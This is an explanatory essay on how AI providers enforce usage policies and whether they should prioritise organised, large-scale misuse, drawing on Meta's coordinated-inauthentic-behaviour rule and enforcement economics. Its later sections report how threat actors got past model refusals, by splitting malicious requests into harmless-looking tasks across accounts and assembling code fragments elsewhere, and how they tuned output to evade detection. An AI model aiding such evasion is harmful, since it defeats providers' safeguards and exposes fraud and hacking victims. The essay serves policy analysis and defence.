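# Coordination and scale as criteria for enforcing rules against AI misuse

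## What does it mean to enforce AI rules by coordination and scale?

Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) models to the public forbid certain uses of them. They monitor for violations and respond by blocking requests, closing accounts and occasionally calling the police. Enforcement by coordination and scale is the idea that a company should judge and rank misuse mainly by how organised and large it is. On this view, a network of fake accounts that spreads propaganda takes priority over one person who writes abusive messages to a neighbour. The idea comes from social media, above all from Meta's policy against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for networks of accounts that use false identities to deceive people about who runs them. The main objection to applying it to AI is that one person with a capable model may now do as much harm as a group.

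### Providers, policies and bans

A provider is a company that offers access to an AI model through an app or an API (a programming interface that lets other software send requests to the model). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the best known. A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, is the provider's published rules on what its models may not be used for. Providers make these rules legally binding by including them in their terms of service or the model's licence.

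Developers' rules vary a good deal. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, the Stanford researcher Klyman (2024) compared the April 2024 policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, while Writer, a smaller company, had 14. Twenty-six developers explicitly prohibited disinformation and the same number prohibited harassment, but only seven named weapons.

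Usage policies cover more people than those who chat with a model directly. In Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, "users" include businesses that build products on Claude and the customers of those businesses, so one account can represent thousands of people.

A ban closes an account or withdraws its access to the service. Bans are common. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), though the company also bans people for breaches such as using Claude from an unsupported country. Because a ban applies to an account, the person behind it can try to open another one, which Anthropic forbids as ban evasion.

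Bans also require the provider to run the model itself. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's sample released their main model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for others to download. The licence still binds someone who runs such a model on their own computer, but the developer has no account to close.

### From refusal to public report

Enforcement usually starts without a human reviewer. The model itself may refuse a request. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains its models to decline requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. Providers also run classifiers, automated systems that flag or block requests and outputs of a given kind. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken its policy. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company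 may temporarily make the filters more sensitive for users who break the rules repeatedly, and relax them after a period with few or no violations.

OpenAI also flags content through user reports and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Trained reviewers read some of the flagged conversations in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, pass the conversation on for closer review or treat it as a violation.

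Sanctions vary in severity. On a help page about account restrictions, OpenAI distinguishes a warning, which leaves access intact, from a temporary suspension and permanent closure. Anthropic may also slow an account down. In *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, OpenAI says it usually responds to a broken rule in ChatGPT with a warning or a blocked reply, and bans people for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances". It can skip the milder sanctions in grave cases. When reviewers find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately and may also close the person's other accounts. Users of both companies can appeal.

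Providers report a small number of users to the police or another authority, which is called a referral. OpenAI investigates further when it sees signs of serious real-world harm, and it notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people. Providers handle child sexual abuse material separately. Anthropic commits to reporting what it detects, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) commits the company to reporting apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for them. Neither company sets a minimum number of images or users for these reports.

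The last step is to publish a takedown report, a company's public account of an operation it found and removed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas ranging from hacking and fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic shared intelligence from these cases with authorities and other companies where it thought that appropriate. It warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" because it picked the most notable and novel ones. People who know AI misuse only from takedown reports will probably think it is more elaborate than it usually is.

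### Five properties behind "coordination and scale"

People who discuss large or organised misuse often fail to distinguish five properties: the number of people who take part, the number of accounts they use, their resources (money, staff, skill, equipment), the size of the effect (measured in victims or audience), and severity (how bad the harm would be if a single misuse succeeded). Each can be high while the other four are low, as these invented cases show.

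| What is high | Invented case |
|---|---|
| Number of people | Thirty members of a chess club share one login to write flattering reviews of the club. |
| Number of accounts | One man opens two hundred free accounts to advertise his band, and nobody reads the posts. |
| Resources | A millionaire spends a fortune on custom software with which one assistant, on one account, fakes a single restaurant review. |
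| Size of effect | One student with one free account invents a story that a singer is retiring, and a million people read it. |
| Severity | One person asks, once, how to poison a relative without leaving a trace. |

Coordination, unlike these five, is a relation between people or accounts that act on a common plan. Suppose ten thousand students who have never met each get a chatbot to write an essay and hand it in as their own. Many people and accounts are involved and the total effect on schools is large, but nobody has coordinated anything. The man with the band acts alone, but he does coordinate, because his two hundred accounts follow one plan. Anyone who proposes scale as a test therefore has to say what it measures, and anyone who proposes coordination has to say whether one person with many accounts counts.

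Published cases also show that a large, coordinated operation can come to light through a single AI account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes banning a ChatGPT account that the company linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had been editing status reports on an influence operation, a deceptive effort to sway public opinion while hiding who runs it. From those reports, OpenAI inferred that the operation involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms.

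Even the number of people involved is not always clear. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported on a Russian campaign that recruited people in Latin America to do research for a fake institute. OpenAI believed the recruits did not know whom they were working for. They acted on a common plan without knowing what it was, so it is debatable whether they should be counted.

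A small actor, meaning a person or small group with few resources and no large organisation behind them, can now also have a large effect. Anthropic reports that a politically motivated hacker with stolen API keys, several unconnected criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims. The company judges that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That comparison is an estimate, and Anthropic chose which cases to publish, but a few genuine cases are enough to show that this is possible.

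Effect is also the hardest property for a provider to observe. OpenAI found that some social media posts from a single AI-generated batch drew tens of thousands of views while others drew almost none, and it attributed such differences mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. In a romance scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait", the scammers' own messages suggested that they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. A provider can count the accounts on its own service, but it has to infer most of the rest from what users type and from traces elsewhere on the internet.

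### Four decisions a criterion can govern

Once a provider has decided which property it cares about, it still has to choose where to apply that property, and there are at least four places.

One place where coordination and scale can matter is in the provider's rules about what to forbid. Almost all of OpenAI's prohibitions, including those on harassment, fraud and weapons development, apply regardless of how many people are involved. Most of Anthropic's do too, but a few make scale or coordination part of the offence. For example, Anthropic forbids automated tools that compromise multiple systems "at scale" and malicious activity coordinated across several accounts.

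Another is monitoring, where quantity often works as a trigger. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older page, describes rules and thresholds that set off automated actions and reviews. For API customers, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* links warnings to "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across the whole account. One bad request among a large customer's many harmless ones may therefore draw no warning, though the same request could weigh more if it came from someone who makes ten requests a day.

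Human investigators' time is scarcer than automated checks. Anthropic ranks and queues cases for human review, and OpenAI reserves its deeper investigations of possible violence for a limited subset of cases. Job advertisements give some idea of what else gets attention. OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator* works on a team that deals with misuse of the company's products, "particularly critical or novel harms". For its separate *Technical Threat Investigator* post, OpenAI wants experience with sophisticated threat actors. "Critical" is closest to severity and "sophisticated" to resources, while "novel" matches none of the five properties. Advertisements are weak evidence of how a team spends its time, but these suggest that investigators look for more than the number of people involved.

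OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists legal requirements, the severity of the violation, and past or repeat violations as factors the company considers when choosing a sanction. These are examples, so other factors may count too, but the list doesn't include coordination or scale.

A provider can answer these four questions differently for the same conduct. It might forbid all fake reviews, scan for them automatically, assign investigators only to networks of reviewers, and then give a lone reviewer and a network the same ban. A reason for one decision is also not always a reason for another. For example, investigators' limited hours justify ranking cases, but not permitting the conduct that ranks lowest.

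### Three versions of the proposal

"Enforce by coordination and scale" can mean three things of very different strength.

In the threshold version, the provider acts against a user only if that user belongs to an organised effort or operates above a certain size. On a strict reading, this includes refusals, because a refusal is a form of enforcement. The model would then answer a lone user who asks how to poison a relative. On a milder reading, the model may still refuse, and only warnings, bans and referrals depend on the threshold.

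In the allocation version, human investigators decide how to spend their time mainly by coordination and scale, taking large or organised cases first. Everyone remains subject to the same prohibitions, filters and automatic sanctions. What happens to the would-be poisoner then depends on how much the automated systems catch and whether investigators have time left for him.

In the one-factor version, the provider weighs coordination and scale alongside severity, the law, past violations and anything else it considers relevant, and any of these other factors can outweigh coordination and scale. The poisoner might therefore go to the top of the queue. This version gives little guidance until the provider decides how much weight each factor gets.

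Common practice most resembles the one-factor version. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes organisation or scale a general condition for enforcement. Both forbid single acts by individuals and can ban people for them. Their investigative work leans somewhat towards the allocation version. The case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 report deal with scam networks, influence operations and suspected state-linked targeting, and none involves a person with a private grudge. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so they may not reflect how it spends its time. Its rule for calling the police also depends on how imminent and credible the danger is, regardless of how many people are behind it. It is hard to tell from outside how much weight either company gives coordination in day-to-day decisions. Klyman found in 2024 that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies, and the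 two companies' public pages describe procedures and factors without giving the weights.

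## Where does the idea of policing coordination come from?

Social media companies had to decide how to judge organised misuse several years before chatbots reached the public. In 2018 Facebook (now Meta) adopted a rule against accounts that work together to deceive people. It has rewritten the rule several times since, and each version changed which networks the company removed.

### Facebook's first definition

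Until 2016 Facebook's security staff dealt mostly with hacked accounts, malware, spam and scams. Then Russian operatives posing as Americans used the site to influence that year's presidential election, and the company had to deal with people who had not stolen anything. In an April 2017 white paper, its executives used the term "false amplification" for coordinated activity by inauthentic accounts to manipulate political discussion. The journalist Silverman (2018) thought this left the limits of acceptable behaviour unclear. He argued that, by Facebook's criteria, some posts it took for Russian propaganda could have come from a Russian immigrant or someone avoiding censorship at home.

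Facebook's next attempt was "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" (CIB). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at the company, told the legal scholar Evelyn Douek that it had planned to use "coordinated inauthentic activity" until it noticed that the acronym would be CIA. Douek recounts this in Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020).

Meta's *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Iran* (2018) gives an early written definition of "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which covers people or organisations that "create networks of accounts to mislead others". In December 2018 Nathaniel Gleicher, then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained the term in a video. *Facebook's Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, an outside analysis of the takedowns, quotes his version, which covers groups that "work together to mislead others" about their identity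 or activities. Both definitions are very broad, since neither sets a minimum size or mentions politics. Gleicher's also doesn't require fake accounts, so read literally it covers friends who use a Facebook group to plan a surprise party.

### Why behaviour looked like neutral ground

Camille François, who worked at Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, gave the best-known explanation of what Facebook was doing. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) divided deceptive campaigns into three parts that a company or government could try to police.

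Actors are the people who knowingly run a covert campaign, such as the Russian military intelligence officers behind the invented persona "Guccifer 2.0". Policing them means finding out who is behind an account, which is closer to counter-espionage than to moderation. Behaviour covers the techniques that let a few people pass for many, from automated accounts to teams of paid commenters. Content is the material they post, such as a false cancer cure or a doctored video. François observed that the American public worried mostly about actors and governments worried mostly about content, while technology companies had converged on behaviour.

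The companies had good reasons. Regulators struggle to define "harmful content", and human rights law protects much of the speech they want removed. Gleicher added in a 2019 policy update that most of what the campaigns post isn't provably false and would be acceptable if real people posted it. A company that deletes such posts for their content takes a side in a political argument, but if it deletes them because the accounts are fake, it can apply the same rule to a government and its opposition.

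Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, told British parliamentarians that if she made tens of thousands of fake accounts to spread the message "Cats are adorable", Facebook would be right to take them down, even if she complained loudly that it was censoring cute cats (Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021).

But judging behaviour makes a company's decisions harder to check, because the platform holds most of the information about who controls an account, while anyone can read a post and judge it. François called this enforcement opaque at all the major companies and wanted much more scrutiny of it, because removing political accounts during an election affects free speech whatever the stated reason. She also didn't think behaviour was enough by itself. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines, citing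 only their behaviour. Later analysis found that the network had also spread doctored pictures of politicians in wheelchairs and hate speech.

François's framework does not include scale. Others added it. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) extended her three letters to five by adding "degree" and "effect", and Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation* mentions a proposal by Alexandre Alaphilippe to add "distribution". The case for judging behaviour therefore does not depend on scale, and a provider that wants to prioritise large operations needs a separate argument.

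### How the rule changed

In 2019 Facebook made the central use of fake accounts a condition of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), and that condition has caused most of the argument since. The revised rule, which is among the older versions of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, defined CIB as the use of multiple Facebook or Instagram assets "working in concert" to mislead, "where the use of fake accounts is central to the operation". An asset is an account, a Page, a group or an event, so one person with several accounts can qualify. The fake-account condition excludes real people who deceive others together under their own names.

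The same revision sorted deception into grades, and Gleicher's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* describes each grade and its penalties. For a domestic campaign with no government behind it, Facebook would remove the accounts and Pages directly involved, including genuine ones. For a campaign run by a foreign actor or a government, it would also remove everything else on the platform that belonged to the people and organisations responsible. It classed spam and other tricks to inflate popularity as ordinary "inauthentic behaviour", and might respond with only a warning or reduced visibility.

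Facebook used behaviour to decide whether a network had broken the rule, but used the actor's identity to decide how severe the penalty should be. The heaviest penalties depended on whether the operator was foreign or a government, so Gleicher can't have been quite right when he wrote in the same post that Facebook acts on behaviour and not on who the actors are. He had a sensible reason for the distinction, since a government that deceives its own citizens can also arrest them.

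Size played little part in either decision. In July 2019 Facebook announced the removal of four networks at once, and *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Thailand, Russia, Ukraine and Honduras* (Gleicher, 2019) reported their sizes. The smallest, in Thailand, had 12 accounts and 10 Pages. Facebook traced some of its activity to a person associated with a Russian government-funded journal.

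In October 2020 the company began to publish examples of deception that "doesn't rise to the level of CIB". In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher described people around the world who used American political quarrels to draw readers to websites full of advertisements or merchandise. These schemes could look just like a political influence operation. He said CIB typically aims to manipulate public debate "for a strategic goal", while ordinary inauthentic behaviour mostly aims to spread content, often for money. This left commercial deception out of CIB, though still against the rules. It also made the classification depend partly on motive, which is harder to observe than a fake account.

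The drawback of requiring fake accounts became obvious after supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. According to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021), a leaked internal report on the "Stop the Steal" campaign concluded that Facebook's focus on fake accounts had kept it from acting against real people who were plotting an insurrection. In September 2021 Facebook responded with a separate policy on "coordinated social harm", which covered networks of mostly real accounts whose members organise to break the site's rules together. It first used the policy against a network around Querdenken, a German movement against pandemic restrictions. The policy covered people whom the CIB rule had missed, but it gave up part of the original idea, because when users aren't lying about who they are, the company has to decide that what they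 are doing is harmful.

Meta later narrowed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) to "particularly sophisticated" deception that met three conditions. The operators had to use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic, use a variety of techniques for strategic ends, and "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". A crude network, or one that existed to sell something, would not qualify.

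The wording in force in late 2026 keeps "particularly sophisticated" and the first condition, drops the other two, and requires "false identities" to be central, where it used to require inauthentic accounts. Under this wording, a fraud ring could now count as CIB, but Meta still classifies fraud separately. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) lists a gift-card fraud network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages under fraud and scams, while its chapter on CIB covers covert influence operations. Meta also removed parts of the wider rule on inauthentic behaviour, including deception about a post's popularity and the named category of government interference.

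Meta's current policy also covers one person with many accounts, since it describes inauthentic behaviour as the work of a network "controlled by the same individual or individuals". The man with two hundred accounts for his band would therefore be engaging in inauthentic behaviour if he passed them off as fans, though his network would probably not be sophisticated enough to count as CIB.

### The Tulsa test

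On 20 June 2020 Trump held a campaign rally in a 19,000-seat arena in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The fire marshal's office counted just under 6,200 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Did TikTok teens and K-pop fans punk Trump’s comeback rally?* (2020). In the days before, a TikTok video by a grandmother from Iowa had inspired large numbers of teenagers and fans of Korean pop music to reserve seats they did not intend to use. They deleted their videos after a day or two to hide the plan, and told each other how to get a spare phone number so they could register with false details. Whether they affected attendance is debatable.

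Douek used the case to ask what coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) means. The teenagers had plainly coordinated and deceived the campaign, but many people found it funny. She asked whether those people would have laughed if believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory had done the same to a Biden rally, or if Russian or Chinese youths had signed up in bulk for anti-lockdown protests.

Facebook's head of security replied on Twitter that the prank would not have counted as coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) because it involved no fake accounts and was meant to mislead people outside Facebook rather than its users. Most of it had happened on other companies' sites.

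This applies the rule consistently. It also wouldn't cover QAnon believers who booked seats from their own accounts, or the Russian youths. But the answer in 2020 depended on conditions that the 2018 definition lacked. Gleicher's original phrase covered people who work together to mislead others about what they are doing, and the teenagers seem to fit that description. The 2026 wording would again exclude them, because no single person or group controlled their accounts.

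"Coordination and authenticity are not binary states but matters of degree", Douek wrote, and deciding where they begin is "far from a value-free judgment call". She noted that a company has to decide, for example, how many accounts make a network, whether misstating one's location or financial ties is enough to make an account fake, and what separates a grassroots movement from a planned operation. Even if Facebook applies its answers evenly to everyone, it still had to choose them, and different choices would have caught different people.

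In the same year, a marketing firm working for Turning Point USA, an American conservative group, recruited teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters and comment on various pages, according to a Facebook threat report cited by CJR. Both groups of teenagers were pursuing a political end together and hiding it. But enlisting supporters to post is also a routine campaign practice, as the researcher Shannon McGregor wrote in WIRED's *What Even Is ‘Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior’ on Platforms?*, and the platforms have not been consistent about when it breaks their rules.

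Platforms usually defend vague standards by arguing that precise ones would teach bad actors how to avoid them. Douek accepted that this might be true, but thought the companies had struck the wrong balance, because outsiders cannot tell whether a decision rests on behaviour or on politics. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, made a similar complaint after two years of takedown reports. Its *Hoodwinked* (2020) described the policy as "still somewhat cloaked in mystery".

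Her other example was the Daily Wire, a conservative American news site. The journalist Judd Legum found 14 large, supposedly independent Facebook Pages that published the site's articles at the same moment with the same text. Facebook said that the accounts behind them weren't fake and that it reserved CIB for the most egregious violations. Months later it admitted that the Pages had broken its rules on branded content. The New York Times reported that the company was reluctant to act because it feared seeming biased against conservatives, which Facebook disputes.

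*Towards a New Typology for 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour'* (snurb.info, 2024) summarises a 2024 conference talk in which Richard Rogers, a scholar of digital methods, returned to the Daily Wire. He argued that Facebook's narrower definitions let it keep dubious coordinated material online. Coordination had once meant false amplification through rapid, repeated posting. After 2022 Meta treated it as part of "adversarial threats", and "inauthentic" came to mean fake accounts run by adversaries. Pages that all push the same articles without obvious hostile intent therefore stay up. Rogers used software that detects accounts sharing the same material, and found that real influence operations and large media organisations can leave the same traces.

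That last finding supports Rogers's critics as much as Rogers. If coordinated posting looks the same whether a newspaper group or an intelligence service does it, then a rule against coordination alone would also cover a great deal of ordinary publishing. Meta therefore needs some further condition, and the dispute is about which one. Some researchers would drop authenticity as a criterion altogether. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, an overview of recent work, describes a 2025 typology by Thiele that grades manipulation campaigns by scale, elaborateness and disguise. This fits Douek's point that everything here is a matter of degree, but a company that adopted the typology would still have to choose a cut-off for each measure.

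### What happened to small and remote cases

The rule defines which networks a company may remove, but Sophie Zhang's evidence is mostly about which of those networks the company actually removes.

Zhang joined Facebook in January 2018 as a data scientist on a team that dealt with fake engagement, mostly spam. In her spare time, with her managers' knowledge, she looked for fake accounts active in politics and found them in many countries, mostly outside rich countries. Facebook fired her in September 2020. On her last day she posted a long memo to colleagues, which BuzzFeed News published.

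Zhang's first big find was a network in Honduras. She told Ortutay (2021), in *Facebook whistleblower*, that it was "very unsophisticated activity", partly "literal bots", and that an employee of the country's president was running it quite openly. Facebook took nine months to start an investigation and eleven and a half to remove the network, which it did in its July 2019 batch of removals. It counted 181 accounts and 1,488 Pages, with about 120,000 followers. The operators had made Pages that looked like personal profiles, with invented names and stock photographs, so counting only the accounts would have missed about nine tenths of the network. According to Zhang, the network returned immediately.

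Facebook took longer to act in Azerbaijan. According to the timeline in Zhang's *Briefing to California Senate Judiciary Committee*, she reported a government troll farm there in August 2019. It harassed the opposition with about a million comments a month, and its staff worked office hours with a lunch break at one. Facebook's teams for Eastern Europe and the Middle East each said they weren't responsible for the country. In February 2020 an investigator confirmed that the ruling party was involved, but an official investigation started only in August, after mass arrests of opposition leaders. Facebook removed the network on 8 October 2020, fourteen months after Zhang's first report and a month after it had fired her.

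Zhang said Facebook ranked such cases partly by their size relative to the whole platform. A few thousand fake accounts are a tiny fraction of two or three billion users, but they could be a large presence in Honduran politics. Geography also mattered, and Rappler reported from the memo that the priority regions were the United States and Western Europe. Zhang told Ortutay that this was not a strict rule and that Facebook did act in small countries, but mostly when an opposition group, a charity, a journalist or an intelligence agency complained. Outsiders could threaten to go to the New York Times, whereas Azerbaijan's government was not going to report its own staff.

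She also thought politics slowed enforcement, since fake accounts with no clear tie to a politician were often easier to remove than accounts that had one. As a result, people who hid their involvement badly or not at all could fare better than people who hid it well. A rule that reserves its strongest category for "particularly sophisticated" deception also tends to favor crude operations like the Honduran network.

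Conspicuous cases, on the other hand, got attention quickly. In early 2020 American news organisations speculated that a Facebook page was a Russian operation, and Facebook investigated urgently. The page was run by a man in North Carolina pretending to be a badly disguised Russian. Before the 2019 British election, Zhang's colleagues asked her about six times to look into "Boris bots", accounts that posted identical praise of Boris Johnson. The accounts belonged to real Britons who were joking. Neither case was a large or organised deception. The Azerbaijani operation was both, and it was still waiting when Facebook investigated the North Carolina page.

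Facebook said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with Zhang's description of its priorities. It pointed out that it had specialist teams and had taken down more than 150 networks, about half of them domestic operations in Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa and the Asia Pacific region. The removals show that Facebook did not ignore those places, but not how long each removal took or how many networks nobody looked for. Zhang compared Facebook's response to that of a husband who, asked whether he washed the dishes yesterday, replies that he always prioritises dishes.

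Zhang is one former employee, and Facebook dismissed her for poor performance. She saw only some teams' work, and she said herself that her reading of executives' motives was partly guesswork. But Facebook hasn't disputed the facts, and it confirmed in its own announcement that the Honduran network existed and was linked to people who managed the government's social media. The company was also limited by how fast it could train investigators. Managers told Zhang that even with unlimited money they could not train enough to cover every country, and she believed them for a while.

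In her memo, she described setting aside case after case as a result, "from Iraq to Indonesia, from Italy to El Salvador", as quoted in Whistleblowers Blog's *I tried doing everything I could within the system*. Each probably had a small impact, she wrote, "but the world is a vast place". Putting the larger case first can be reasonable each time, yet the harm from all the cases nobody deals with can still add up to a large total.

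### From social networks to AI models

AI providers can adopt part of Facebook's approach. Like Facebook, they would rather not judge political opinions, and a network of invented personas gives them grounds to close accounts regardless of what the personas argue for. They will also face the same difficulties, because they must decide how many accounts make a network and what to compare a case with before calling it small. But Facebook's rule is based on the assumption that most of the posts would be acceptable if real people had written them, so the harm lies in the deception. That is often untrue of AI misuse. A request for working ransomware is dangerous even if one person makes it under their own name. A chatbot account also has no followers, so a false name on it deceives only the provider. Meta itself uses other criteria when people try to use its chatbot, Meta AI, for hacking. It sorts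 suspicious prompts by what the user requests, allows educational and defensive requests, and says it may act against "particularly persistent or adversarial attempts" to get forbidden output, which a single user can make.

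## Why might a provider put organised campaigns first?

Five arguments support putting organised campaigns first. Investigators' time is limited, a few actors may cause most of the harm, organised actors adapt and come back, judging conduct may intrude less on private conversations than judging content, and publicity may deter organisations more than individuals. All five concern what investigators should do first, so they support the allocation version of the proposal much better than the threshold version.

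### The economics of incomplete enforcement

The argument from limited time goes back at least to the economist Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which asks how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders should go unpunished. Becker adds up the losses from crime and looks for the amount of enforcement that makes the total smallest. One part of the total is the net damage from offences, D(O) = H(O) − G(O), where O is the number of offences, H the harm they do and G the gain to the offenders. The other part is the cost of catching, convicting and punishing people. More spending on police makes conviction more likely, which usually reduces the number of offences, but past some point catching one more offender costs more than the damage it prevents.

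His fellow Chicago economist Stigler (1974) turned this into advice for enforcement agencies in his 1970 essay *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. He argued that an extra dollar spent on enforcement should do as much good, by preventing harm, as it would if spent elsewhere. Stigler complained that agencies instead reported how busy they were. In fiscal 1966 the US Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants to check the labelling of furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, but those figures didn't show whether it should have inspected more plants or fewer. With a proper criterion, he wrote, an agency would stop seeking "numerous, easy cases to dress up its record" and pursue people who offend often or do a lot of damage. Anthropic's total of closed accounts similarly doesn't show how much harm the closures prevented.

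Stigler also explained why penalties have to rise with the offence, so that people still have a reason to stop at the lesser one. He called this marginal deterrence. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take $5,000. This limits how far an agency that rarely catches small offenders can make up for it by punishing the few it catches very heavily. Heavier penalties do add deterrence, which is roughly the probability of punishment multiplied by its size, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as $100.

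A provider has reason to use warnings and temporary suspensions for minor violations, because someone banned for life over one crude insult has little to lose by trying fraud next. A ban is a weak deterrent anyway if a new account is free. Penalising only organised groups would also be a mistake, because lone users would then face no penalty even for grave offences.

### A worked example

Suppose an investigator can either look into a suspected campaign or review automated alerts about individual users. The two can be compared by multiplying the chance that a case is real by the harm that acting on it would prevent, then dividing by the hours the case takes. The numbers below are invented.

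| Type of case | Hours per case | Chance it is real | Harm prevented if real | Expected harm prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 50 | 60% | 100 units | 1.2 units |
| Individual alert | 0.25 | 1% | 20 units | 0.8 units |
| Individual alert, better targeted | 0.25 | 2% | 20 units | 1.6 units |
| Campaign with little effect | 50 | 60% | 10 units | 0.12 units |

With the numbers in the first two rows, the investigator should take the campaign. The alerts should come first if 2% of them are real, or if the campaign would have caused only 10 units of harm. The choice changes at 1.5% for the alerts and about 67 units for the campaign, and a provider is unlikely to know either quantity well enough to be sure which to put first.

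Comparing averages can also lead to a poor decision. Suppose ten of 1,000 alerts are real, and an automated filter ranks eight of those ten among the top 200. Reviewing the top 200 takes 50 hours and prevents 160 units of harm, while 50 hours on the campaign prevent 60 on average. Reviewing the other 800 takes 200 hours and prevents 40. The investigator should start with the top 200 alerts, then work on the campaign, and review the remaining alerts only if there is nothing better to do. This is Stigler's rule applied to hours, and it gives neither category automatic priority.

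Better tools can also change the order. Meta has started using language models to take posts out of reviewers' queues when it is highly confident that they break no rules, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). If a similar tool cut the human time per alert from fifteen minutes to five without missing real cases, even the 1% alerts would be worth 2.4 units an hour, twice as much as the campaign.

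The harm figures are the hardest to estimate, because they depend on what would have happened without enforcement. Stigler used the US Secret Service as an example. It reported that counterfeit money cost the public about $1.7 million in fiscal 1967, and it spent perhaps half of its $17 million budget on suppressing counterfeiting. The small loss might mean that the Secret Service was wasting money, or that it was very good at its job. To find out, it needed to know how much the losses would rise if it spent a dollar less. Similarly, if a campaign reached few people while platforms were removing its accounts throughout, the removals might have been unnecessary or very effective.

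The calculation also leaves out people whom the provider wrongly suspects. If 1% of alerts are real, reviewers read 99 innocent people's conversations for every offender they find. Stigler counted the burden on innocent people against enforcement, and doing the same here would make reviewing the alerts less worthwhile. But a mistaken campaign investigation can lead the provider to close many innocent accounts at once.

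So limited time means that a provider has to choose, but it doesn't settle the choice in favour of campaigns. People who favour campaigns can reply that investigating one often has wider benefits, since the provider learns techniques that help it catch other groups and can pass them on to other companies. That is a good reason to value the investigation at more than the harm the campaign was doing at the time. The provider also decides how many investigators to employ, and by Stigler's rule it should keep hiring as long as another investigator prevents more harm than he or she costs.

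### Are the worst offenders organised?

Putting organised campaigns first makes more sense if a few actors cause most of the harm, because stopping one of them then prevents a lot of it. Some published cases fit this pattern. OpenAI judged that the Cambodian network behind the "Date Bait" romance scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. Anthropic described a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, that broke into one software company and used the access to take data from about 200 of its customers.

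Adding up the victims can exaggerate the harm, though. Stigler argued that a theft of $1,000 is more than twice as bad as a theft of $500, because each further dollar lost matters more to the victim. By the same reasoning, a scam that takes ten dollars from each of a thousand people does less harm than one that takes $10,000 from one pensioner.

A more serious objection is that the few worst offenders may be individuals rather than organisations. Some of the hackers in Anthropic's report worked alone, and the company concludes that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". A provider that looked only for groups would miss these people. Takedown reports can't show how harm is distributed, because providers choose which cases to include.

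Organisation may still be a useful clue when investigators know almost nothing else about a case. Fifty linked accounts are more likely to be involved in serious misuse than one account picked at random. Once investigators have a decent estimate of the harm, however, the number of people behind it adds little. Stigler's advice to pursue frequent and damaging offenders applies equally to groups and individuals.

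### Actors who come back

Organised actors are also harder to stop with automatic refusals. In the cyber cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, so the operators asked for things that looked harmless. One group of Korean-speaking users gave each account a narrow job, such as setting up a private network or converting a browser extension. A filter that checks each request separately is unlikely to block these. OpenAI therefore says it looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

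Operators also change their methods when they learn how people spot them. One scam network asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its messages, after months of online discussion about whether they were a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to write work reports about how social media platforms detect fake accounts and how to make their own accounts last.

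The other half of this argument is that most individuals give up when a model refuses, so providers don't need to investigate them. That is plausible for someone acting on impulse, but hard to check because a provider can't see what people do after they leave its service. Some individuals also persist. OpenAI linked several of the accounts in its October 2025 report to a single Russian-speaking operator, who responded to refusals by asking for pieces of code that they could probably assemble into malware elsewhere.

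Investigating organised actors may also achieve little if they always return. The same OpenAI report describes a Russian influence operation, "Stop News", that had come back after an earlier ban. In October 2025 the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. According to OpenAI, the model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without its help.

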